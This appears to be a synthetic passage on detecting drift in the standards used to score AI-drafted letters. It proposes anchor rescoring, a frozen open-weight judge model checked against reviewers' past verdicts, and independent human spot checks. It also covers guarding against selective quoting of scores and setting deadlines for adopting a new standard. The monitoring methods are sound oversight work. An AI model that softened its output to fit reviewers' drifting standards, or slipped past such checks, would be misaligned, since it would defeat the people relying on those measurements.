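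Anchors measure change only by reviewers' present standard. When today's reviewers rescore last year's letters, the anchor estimate is (7.1 − 6.6) − (7.0 − 7.0), an improvement of 0.5 points, which is correct by that standard. The old standard would give the same result if reviewers had only become more lenient, because they would add the same amount to every letter. But if their values have changed, the letters can improve by one standard and get worse by the other.

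The hard part is therefore scoring new letters by last year's standard. Asking reviewers to remember how they used to judge is unlikely to work, because instructions to be consistent helped little in the blue-dot experiments. It would be better to write the standard down early, with examples of letters that passed and failed and the reason for each. An unchanged open-weight judge model can then apply it, if its verdicts match the reviewers' original ones on old letters that were not among its examples. The judge model may still misjudge a new style of letter, so people who have not been reviewing the AI's work should check a sample of the judge model's scores.

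Two scores also let a manager quote whichever looks better. To prevent that, the office should decide in advance what each score is for. It should use the fixed score to detect drift, because the standard behind it cannot soften along with the letters. The office should then use its considered present judgment to decide whether the old standard was mistaken. Until it decides, it can follow Carroll and colleagues' most cautious rule and keep the old tone, since the new tone is better by only one of the two standards. Following that rule indefinitely would block every real change of mind, so the office needs a deadline for deciding, perhaps two or three months.

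If the office adopts the new tone, it should record the decision as it would a baseline reset and keep reporting the original score, so that small revisions can't add up unnoticed. Some requirements should not be open to revision in this way. For example, a letter that discourages people from using their right to appeal should fail even if every reviewer has come to find it normal.
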